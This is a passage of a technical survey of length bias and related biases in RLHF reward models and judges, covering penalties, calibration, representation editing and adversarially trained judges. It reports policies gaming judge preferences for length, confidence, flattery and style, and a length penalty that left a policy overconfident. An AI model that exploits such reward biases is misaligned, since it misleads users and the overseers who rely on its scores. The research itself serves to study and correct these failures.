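| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
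| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Both benchmarks use judges other than the one that supplied the rewards. AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length, but the Arena-Hard scores here are uncorrected. For the smaller model, ordinary GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 19 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by six, so a developer looking only at Arena-Hard would have missed the decline. GR3 did at least as well on both benchmarks with far fewer tokens, which suggests most of the added length had no value. But the benchmark judges may share other biases with the reward model, and the researchers tracked no trait besides length.

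The chat runs used an α of only 0.00133. An answer of average length kept 99.9% of its score, and one twice as long kept 99.7%. This small difference was enough to halve the larger model's answer length on Arena-Hard, probably again because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Once the policy's answers clearly beat the reference answers, their converted scores cluster near 1, and a difference of 0.1% can determine which ones training reinforces.

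### Brevity bonuses for good answers

Another approach rewards brevity only in answers that are already good. With a verifier, the code can apply the length term only to correct answers, which is mathematically the same as multiplying that term by a correctness score of 0 or 1. A reward model's scores have no natural pass mark, so developers have to choose a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several in chat training, and each produced a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the starting policy. Part of the loss may come from a judge that overrates length, because they measured it with the training reward itself. NVIDIA sets the threshold relative to the group. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final answer each get an extra 0.5 points if they score in the group's top fifth.

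*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) argues that length penalties are riskier when scores are fine-grained, because many answers then score close to the group's mean and a small deduction can push them across it. The researchers applied GR3 with α = 0.3 to stored groups of answers and counted how many advantages changed sign. With the original scores, 5.1% did for a reward model, 11.5% for a prompted judge and 18.6% for a judge with rubrics, an average of 11.7%. Converting the scores to pass or fail reduced the average to 0.3%.

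Their own method, QGLAS, computes the advantages from the judge's scores alone and adds the length term afterwards. It gives a bonus only to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. In the group of four above, the three correct answers would start at +0.58, and only the two shorter ones would gain a bonus. The bonus shrinks when the good answers differ clearly in score, so length matters most when they are nearly equal in quality.

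Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended prompts with the Skywork reward model and compared the methods at strengths that shortened responses by about 30%. Each row is the average of three runs, except for the untrained model:

| Training | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| No length control | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
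| GR3 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |
| NVIDIA's control | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 2,877 |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |

Averaged over the three tests, GR3 and NVIDIA's control each kept about 75% of the improvement from training, and QGLAS kept 102%. With the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, trained once per method, GR3 kept 70%, NVIDIA's control 68% and QGLAS 98%. Part of the difference comes from reversing the sign of some advantages. When Weng and colleagues set every reversed advantage in GR3 to zero, it kept 87% of the improvement at about the same length.

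GPT-4.1, not the training judge, graded the hard prompts and the creative writing, and a program checked the instructions in IFBench. But for Qwen3-4B, creative writing supplied more than 90% of the net improvement, so the 102% mostly reflects GPT-4.1's creative writing grades. On IFBench, training with the reward model made both policies worse even without length control. GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.0 to 40.1, and with QGLAS it scored 39.0. When Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge or a prompted judge instead, its IFBench score rose to about 33. The reward model therefore caused the decline, and controlling length did not reverse it. The researchers didn't measure confidence, flattery or formatting.

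These results are less favourable to GR3 than those of its developers, who found that it halved response length with no visible drawback. The experiments differ in several ways. Li, Lou and colleagues trained models without written reasoning, while Weng and colleagues counted reasoning tokens too. Weng and colleagues also turned off division by the standard deviation, so they needed a much larger α to shorten the responses.

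QGLAS also loses some of the improvement when the pressure to shorten responses is strong enough. It kept 110% of the improvement when it shortened responses by 26%, 91% at 35% and 74% at 46%. GR3 kept 94% of the improvement when it shortened responses by 17%, and 45% at 49%.

### Length control in released models

NVIDIA reports that its group-relative control reduced Nemotron 3 Nano's verbosity by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. It doesn't give scores for a run without the control or say which accuracy measure it used. The finished model did well on many outside benchmarks, but those results don't isolate the effect of the length control. NVIDIA also doesn't report how the control affected other traits.

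NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) describes a small model for voice assistants and game characters, made by further training Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it. The model's reasoning and answers both grew longer during training. NVIDIA responded by strengthening the group-relative penalties and switching off overlong filtering, which excludes responses cut off at the length limit from the update. This controlled the length, but accuracy improved more when NVIDIA alternated between tight and loose settings during training. That fits the finding in *Implicit Compression Regularization* that constant pressure to shorten responses first removes redundancy and then useful reasoning. However, NVIDIA gives no figures comparing runs with and without the alternation.

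Bolt's evaluation was broader than those in the other trials, covering 21 benchmarks scored mostly by outside judges or programs. Bolt had the highest average score of the models compared and wrote the fewest tokens. In NVIDIA's own test of brevity, a judge grades answer quality separately from length, and the published score is the average of the two. Bolt scored 82.5 and Gemma 80.0, but the quality of Bolt's answers could still have been lower. Bolt scored slightly lower than Gemma on a test of empathy and social reasoning (39.4 against 41.2), though any part of the training could have caused this.

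Shorter reasoning may also affect safety. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) studied several ways to compress reasoning and found that some models became less trustworthy. One explanation it suggests but does not test is that a model may use part of its reasoning to consider whether an answer could cause harm, and compression can remove this step.

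## Can a reward model be made to ignore length and other cues?

A length penalty corrects the reward after the reward model has scored an answer, and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the reward model ignored length, developers wouldn't need a penalty, and a method similar to the one that made it do so might work for traits that are harder to count, such as confidence or flattery. Researchers have tried changing how the reward model is trained, subtracting an estimate of the bias from its scores, and editing the numbers inside the model that represent an answer.

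Most of these studies score existing answers, which shows whether the corrected judge ranks them better. Only a few train a policy on the corrected scores, which is needed to show that the policy's own answers become less biased.

### A separate output for length

A reward model normally ends in a linear layer, or head. The head multiplies each number in the model's internal representation of an answer by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two heads that read the same representation, one for quality and one for length. Their training loss has three parts:

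- The sum of the two heads' scores has to predict which answer people preferred, as in the usual Bradley–Terry model.
- The length head's score has to correlate with the answer's length as strongly as possible, and the quality head's score as weakly as possible. The loss adds the size of the quality head's correlation and subtracts the length head's, so its lowest possible value is −1.
- The two heads' weights have to be at right angles, so that the heads use different parts of the representation.

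After this training, Chen and colleagues discarded the length head and used the quality head alone as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The length head is useful during training because people often prefer longer answers, as they did in 66% of pairs in the test data. A single head can fit such labels partly by scoring long answers higher. With two heads, the length head can fit this pattern, and the quality head has to fit the rest.

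On fixed answers, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But it still tended to favor longer answers. It was right on 82.4% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. These figures imply that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation can still be near zero because it is calculated across answers to many prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so a correlation of zero across prompts doesn't guarantee that length goes unrewarded.

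Chen and colleagues also trained policies from Vicuna-7B with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, under many settings. They had GPT-4 compare the trained policies' answers with those of the starting policy, which averaged 220 tokens. At every average length from 210 tokens upwards, the best score among policies trained with ODIN was higher than the best among those trained with the ordinary reward model. This was true even though the ordinary reward model's runs covered a wider range of settings, including length penalties and limits on extreme rewards.

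Eight students then compared policies with similar average lengths. They preferred the ones trained with ODIN, by a wider margin at longer lengths. So ODIN improved answers at a given length, and a preference for short text can't explain the result. Answer length still varied with the training settings. Scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning held steady, but the experiments didn't measure confidence or flattery.

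### Fitting the bias and subtracting it

Training a new reward model is expensive, and many developers use a public one. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing model. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on its length. Given a large set of scored answers, they estimate the average score at each length and subtract it:

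corrected score = score − average score of answers of that length

Suppose answers of 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of 2,000 characters score 2.6. A short answer that scores 2.3 is 0.3 above the average for its length, while a long one that scores 2.7 is only 0.1 above, so the correction ranks the short answer higher.

Few answers have exactly the same length, so the method uses local regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

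The method relies on the assumption that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. If longer answers really are better, the correction also removes the points they earned for being better, as a penalty per token does. Its advantage over a fixed penalty is that it measures the slope for each reward model. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank chatbots, a penalty of 0.001 points per character had no effect with one reward model and made the ranking worse with another, because reward models use different scales.

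In a test on fixed answers with 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. Combining the two raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, by 3.1 points on average. The same method works for other things that code can count. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

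The training test used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on stored pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The policy wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt formed a pair. Compared with uncorrected scores, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B, and a fixed penalty also helped.

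These results come from trained policies, but DPO is a weaker test than reinforcement learning. The policy generates no new answers during DPO training, so it has less opportunity to find the judge's remaining errors.

### Length-controlled win rates

The measure in that test, the length-controlled win rate, applies a similar correction to evaluation. In the benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, a regression estimates how its preference depends on the model, the instruction and the difference in length. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

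Controlling for length can change which reward model looks better. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), reward models picked the best of eight answers from a seven-billion-parameter model. An ordinary reward model's picks averaged 170 tokens and won 74.0% of comparisons, while ODIN's averaged 123 tokens and won 73.3%. With length control, ODIN had the higher win rate, at 71.6% compared with 70.3% for the ordinary model.

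*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the regression fits one adjustment to all examples, so the adjustment may not hold for new prompts. The regression also corrects only for length. If a policy has learned to sound more confident and GPT-4 rates confident answers higher, the length-controlled win rate still rises.

### A bias that isn't a straight line

ODIN's loss targets linear correlation, but a reward model's preference for length can level off as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the relation between length and score. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small neural network to predict its score from the answer's length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model on human preferences while pushing the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions towards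 zero. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

In their data, the score rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens and more slowly from 100 to 200. Beyond 200 tokens, the relation was mostly noise. Current chat models often give much longer answers, so this curve provides little evidence about how length affects their scores.

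On fixed answers, Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| ODIN | 78.7 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2 | 67.4 | 69.0 |

ODIN narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pairs only slightly, while FiMi-RM nearly closed it. FiMi-RM's overall accuracy was lower partly because a preference for length helps on this test, where the better answer was the longer one in 58% of the pairs.

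Zhao and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using each reward model to relabel stored pairs of answers. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, FiMi-RM shortened the average answer from 180 to 140 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.1% to 70.2%. ODIN barely changed either figure. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, all three win rates were within a point. The researchers didn't test FiMi-RM in reinforcement learning, where the policy could learn new ways to raise its score.

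Users sometimes want a long answer, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and a reward model that ignores length entirely can't tell whether the policy has given one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, ICLR 2026) train the reward model to distinguish a preference for an answer's content from a requirement about its length. They add examples to the preference data and use a modified Bradley–Terry model. One version trains a reward model, and another applies the idea directly in DPO. They report that the approach reduces length bias and helps models follow length instructions, which fine-tuned models often fail to do.

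### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Calibration requires a numeric measure of the unwanted trait, and flattery can't be counted the way characters can. Fein and colleagues instead look for the trait inside the reward model, using pairs of answers that differ in it. They tested five reward models: three from Skywork, one from AllenAI and an older one based on DeBERTa.

To study length, they built sets of three answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, averaging 477 words. If verbosity didn't affect the reward model, it would rank the original and verbose correct solutions above the wrong one equally often.

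After the reward model has read an answer, its last layer holds a list of numbers, h, which the head turns into a score. Fein and colleagues average h over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which h tends to move when a solution becomes more verbose. They then remove that direction from every answer's representation:

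h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, nothing remains along p. If the head is linear, with weights w, the new score is

w · h − α(p · h)(w · p)

so the correction subtracts what the verbosity direction contributed to the score.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, the first of which tracks verbosity, so p = (1, 0). A verbose answer has h = (3, 2) and a concise one has h = (1, 2). With weights of 0.5 and 1, they score 3.5 and 2.5. Removing the first number gives both a score of 2. If the first weight is −0.5, the reward model penalises verbosity and the answers score 0.5 and 1.5, but both still score 2 after the correction. The correction can therefore remove a penalty on verbosity as well as a reward for it. It needs no retraining, and it can remove several biases at once if their directions are first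 made perpendicular to each other.

### When the correction goes too far

Removing a penalty turned out to matter, because the four newer reward models penalised verbosity in the mathematics test. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one, in per cent, before and after Fein and colleagues removed the verbosity direction:

| Reward model | Concise correct, before | After | Verbose correct, before | After |
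|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model shows the classic length bias. Its preference for long text gave it 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose, but it did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove this preference. Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that a model scores a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong answer on 44% of the problems when the correct solution was verbose, compared with 19% when it was concise.

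Other tests suggest that the AllenAI model doesn't penalise length in general. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took general preference pairs, shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one. The AllenAI model then reversed 38% of the verdicts it had originally got right. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, its scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.37). Removing the direction found in the mathematics solutions raised the correlation to 0.44. Part of that correlation may be legitimate, but a correction that helps on mathematics could still increase the reward for length in chat.

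### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested for confidence bias by adding a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers from four question sets. A good judge should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. But all five reward models strongly favoured direct answers. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

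Removing the hedging direction reduced the drop to less than 2 points for every model and slightly reversed it for two. The reward models' remaining preference for direct answers also depended more on whether they could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally preferred direct answers almost 100% of the time either way. After the correction, it preferred them 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% of the time on those it got wrong.

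Removing too much can destroy useful information. In another test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred confidence level and whether it had identified the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The right strength therefore depends on the model, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

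### Biases that resist a linear correction

Fein and colleagues divide biases by whether removing a direction corrects them, and classify length, uncertainty and position as biases that can be corrected this way. Position here means where the correct option appears in a list within the prompt, not the order in which a pairwise judge sees two answers. The correction was uneven even within this group. On multiple-choice mathematics, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.6.

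Sycophancy was harder to correct. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and checked which answer the reward model preferred. On questions they otherwise ranked correctly, the reward models preferred a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion when they would otherwise have been wrong. For the AllenAI model on MMLU, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, while agreement with these correct ones fell from 83% to 37%. The reward model seems to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing the direction reduces both.

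The other resistant bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one model's writing compared with that of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for a Skywork reward model that favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A policy could raise its reward by imitating a favoured model without improving its answers.

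The evidence that style bias is hard to correct is less direct than it is for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the reward models' internal numbers, then removed the direction it had used and trained another. For style, the first classifier only partly succeeded, which suggests that no single direction captures the whole bias. But the second did little better than chance, and the result was similar for several of the biases that can be corrected.

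Removing the length direction only lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the corrected reward models still ranked ordinary answers about as well. All the results here on verbosity, hedging, sycophancy and style come from fixed answers. Fein and colleagues also used corrected models for best-of-N selection but didn't train a policy.

### Training judges on misleading answers

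A prompted judge gives a written verdict, so researchers can train it to recognise and disregard misleading cues in its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues first measured how easily such cues mislead 18 existing judges. They altered answer pairs in 12 ways that make the worse answer look better, such as adding citations, a neat layout or a more confident tone, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs did not reliably predict how often this happened. Two reward models were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but the alterations reversed 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

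For training, GPT-4o wrote additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one of the cues. For cues outside the answers, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, the researchers changed the context instead. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the examples that failed this check, 11.9% of the total.

The prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learned from a small number of GPT-4o's written judgements. Zhou and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, giving 1 point for a verdict that matched the known preference and deducting 0.5 for a badly formatted one. They trained a reward model on the same kind of data by requiring it to score the good answer above several bad ones at once. The table compares each with a version trained in the same way but without the misleading examples. All figures are percentages:

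| Judge | Misleading examples | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | No | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Prompted judge | Yes | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Reward model | No | 30.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| Reward model | Yes | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

The training roughly halved the prompted judge's reversals and cut the reward model's by more than half, but the last column suggests another overcorrection. Both trained judges were about five points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones, whereas a judge that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate on both. The cue always favoured the worse answer in the training examples, so the judges may have learned to treat a citation or a neat layout as a sign of a bad answer. The rewriting may also have made some pairs easier to judge. The count of reversals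 can't separate these explanations because it includes only verdicts that change from right to wrong, but testing pairs in which the better answer has the citation or the neat layout would help.

The training also made the prompted judge worse at ordinary judging. It scored between 0.7 and 3.7 points lower on four general benchmarks than the version trained without misleading examples. Adding more misleading examples didn't help. When Zhou and colleagues raised the ratio of misleading to ordinary examples from 1:4 to 1:1, reversals rose slightly to 11.9%, and accuracy on one of the general benchmarks fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

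These results also come from fixed answers, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy with the improved judges. If the judges do penalise the cues themselves, a policy trained on their scores could learn to leave out citations and headings even where readers need them.

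## Where does the pressure go when one bias is removed?

Suppose a policy writes two answers to a factual question. The first is correct but hedged, takes 200 tokens and gets a score of 3.0 from the judge. The second is wrong but states its answer flatly in 170 tokens, and it scores 2.9. Training slightly favours the correct answer. A length penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 1.0 and 1.2, so training now favours the wrong one. The correct answer's extra 30 tokens add 0.3 points to its penalty, which is three times its original lead.

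The covariance formula extends this example to everything the policy writes. With a penalty of λ per token, gentle training changes the average of any trait g by about

(Cov(g, score) − λ × Cov(g, length)) / β

If a policy's confident answers tend to be shorter, a length penalty makes the policy more confident, even if the judge's scores don't depend on confidence. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all scored direct answers higher than hedged ones, so with such a judge, both the scores and the length penalty push the policy towards confidence.

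### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts. The reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and they did four runs at each penalty.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from MMLU, where the policy picks a letter, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, where it writes a short factual answer and states the probability that it is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the TriviaQA answers with the known correct answers. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the policy's answers to another set of questions and recorded how often it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

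| | Before training | No penalty | 4 per 100 tokens | 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

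Accuracy and confidence stayed near their starting levels in the runs without a penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points in those runs and by 43 points with the stronger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

Stated confidence also became a weaker indicator of correctness. The fifth row shows the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no significant change, so a developer who checked only those would have thought that the penalty shortened answers without doing any harm.

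The result is clear only for the stronger penalty. At 4 points per 100 tokens, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.47 to 0.57, which overlaps with the interval for no penalty (0.53 to 0.58). At 8 points it is 0.29 to 0.52, entirely below the no-penalty interval. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about ±0.03 of uncertainty, so the four runs must have differed a lot from one another.

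The penalty was also large in absolute terms. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer at the 256-token training cap loses about 20 points, and cutting an answer from 204 to 170 tokens gains 2.7. Whether that gain outweighs a typical difference in quality depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary, which Lamparth and colleagues don't report. A milder penalty, or one that compares lengths within a group, might do less harm, but the GR3 and QGLAS experiments didn't measure confidence, so their results don't settle the question.

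The reason accuracy fell is less clear. TriviaQA answers are short, so the policy didn't need the tokens that the penalty discouraged. The stable MMLU scores suggest that it still had the knowledge but used it less well when writing freely. More refusals would also lower measured accuracy, and the researchers think an increase is unlikely, but they didn't count them. They also didn't test how strongly this reward model favours stated confidence at a given length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that preference from the tendency of confident answers to be short.

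### The possible outcomes

To classify what a correction does, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one trained on the original reward and one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether real quality changed, and whether the average of any unwanted trait other than the targeted one changed:

| Real quality | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
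| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"No effect" means no effect on these measurements. The correction may still have changed the policy in other ways, which would show up in the KL divergence between the two policies. The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so it would also include a correction that reduced flattery.

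How a result is classified depends on what researchers measure. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as real quality and confidence as an unwanted trait, so their result counts as harmful substitution. The same runs would count as neutral substitution if MMLU were the measure of quality, and would look like overcorrection if confidence had not been measured.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve on the original reward. Or the targeted trait may carry real information about quality, so even a weak correction does harm. Developers can distinguish these cases by training with several correction strengths between zero and full. If none improves quality, they should reconsider the target rather than keep adjusting the correction.

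### Why stored answers can't reveal the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark of stored answers can distinguish among success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses an invented case that is simple enough to solve exactly.

Each answer has a length, a confidence and a real quality, all scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the sum of all three, so it wrongly rewards length and confidence. The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality. In the benchmark's stored answers, the three numbers are unrelated.

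Now apply the same judge and the same correction to four starting policies. They differ only in how length goes together with confidence and quality in their own answers. All three traits follow bell curves, which makes the covariance formula exact. Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of any other trait by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. With β = 1, the results are:

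| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a positive correlation between the two unwanted traits, so the untargeted one falls. The negative correlation here fits the example of hedging, and the argument works the same way.)

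Removing the reward for length improves a policy if its long answers tend to be worse than its short ones, and harms it if they tend to be better. But every benchmark score is the same in all four rows, because the stored answers, the judge and the correction are the same. Adding more stored answers or more kinds of bias to the benchmark doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

The theorem shows that benchmarks can mislead, but not how often they do. In practice they are somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Such a benchmark can help a developer choose between reward models, but it can't confirm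 that a particular correction worked.

The proof also requires that the stored answers differ from those of the starting policy. If the benchmark consists of the starting policy's answers, an evaluator who knows β can weight each one by exp(R/β) and estimate how the trained policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

Tests that look only at rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but under a KL penalty this has the same effect as doubling β. The targeted bias can then shrink only because training has become weaker. GRPO cancels a uniform change in scale when it divides by the standard deviation, but not every training method includes that step.

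Measuring the trained policies is enough to determine the outcome, because the outcome depends on the changes in average quality and in the averages of the other unwanted traits. An evaluator can estimate these averages by sampling answers from both policies, then look up the result in the table of outcomes. The difficulty is that the evaluator must be able to measure real quality and must have a complete list of unwanted traits. Averages can also hide a change, such as when a policy becomes more confident on some questions and less confident on others.

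### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two earlier length corrections. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average score at each length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction inside the reward model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models chose the best one with and without each correction.

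On the chat prompts from AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, measured the usual way, across all answers to all prompts. But best-of-N, like GRPO, only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Subtracting a length trend fitted across different questions can create a bias toward shorter answers within each question. Suppose a judge gives two answers to a simple question, of 100 and 200 tokens, a score of 1 each, and two answers to a harder question, of 300 and 400 tokens, a score of 3 each. The judge has no preference for length within either question, yet across all four answers its scores rise by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that trend gives adjusted scores of 0.2 and −0.6 for the simple question and 0.6 and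 −0.2 for the harder one. The overall correlation between length and score is now zero, but the shorter answer to each question scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one.

The table shows the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts and how often the answers chosen after each correction beat those chosen before it. The win rates control for length, and 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After direction removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removal |
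|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models penalised length within chat prompts. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, all five models rewarded length after calibration, and the four newer ones depended on length more strongly than before. Calibration significantly lowered the chat win rate for two reward models and reduced the AllenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. The overall correlation of 0.037 did not reveal these failures.

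Direction removal did better, bringing the correlation within chat prompts closer to zero for every reward model and improving the win rate for four of them. But for the AllenAI model, it removed most of the length dependence and produced the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest penalty on length and slightly improved its win rate. The correlation within prompts is therefore a better measure than the correlation across them, but it still doesn't predict whether the chosen answers improve.

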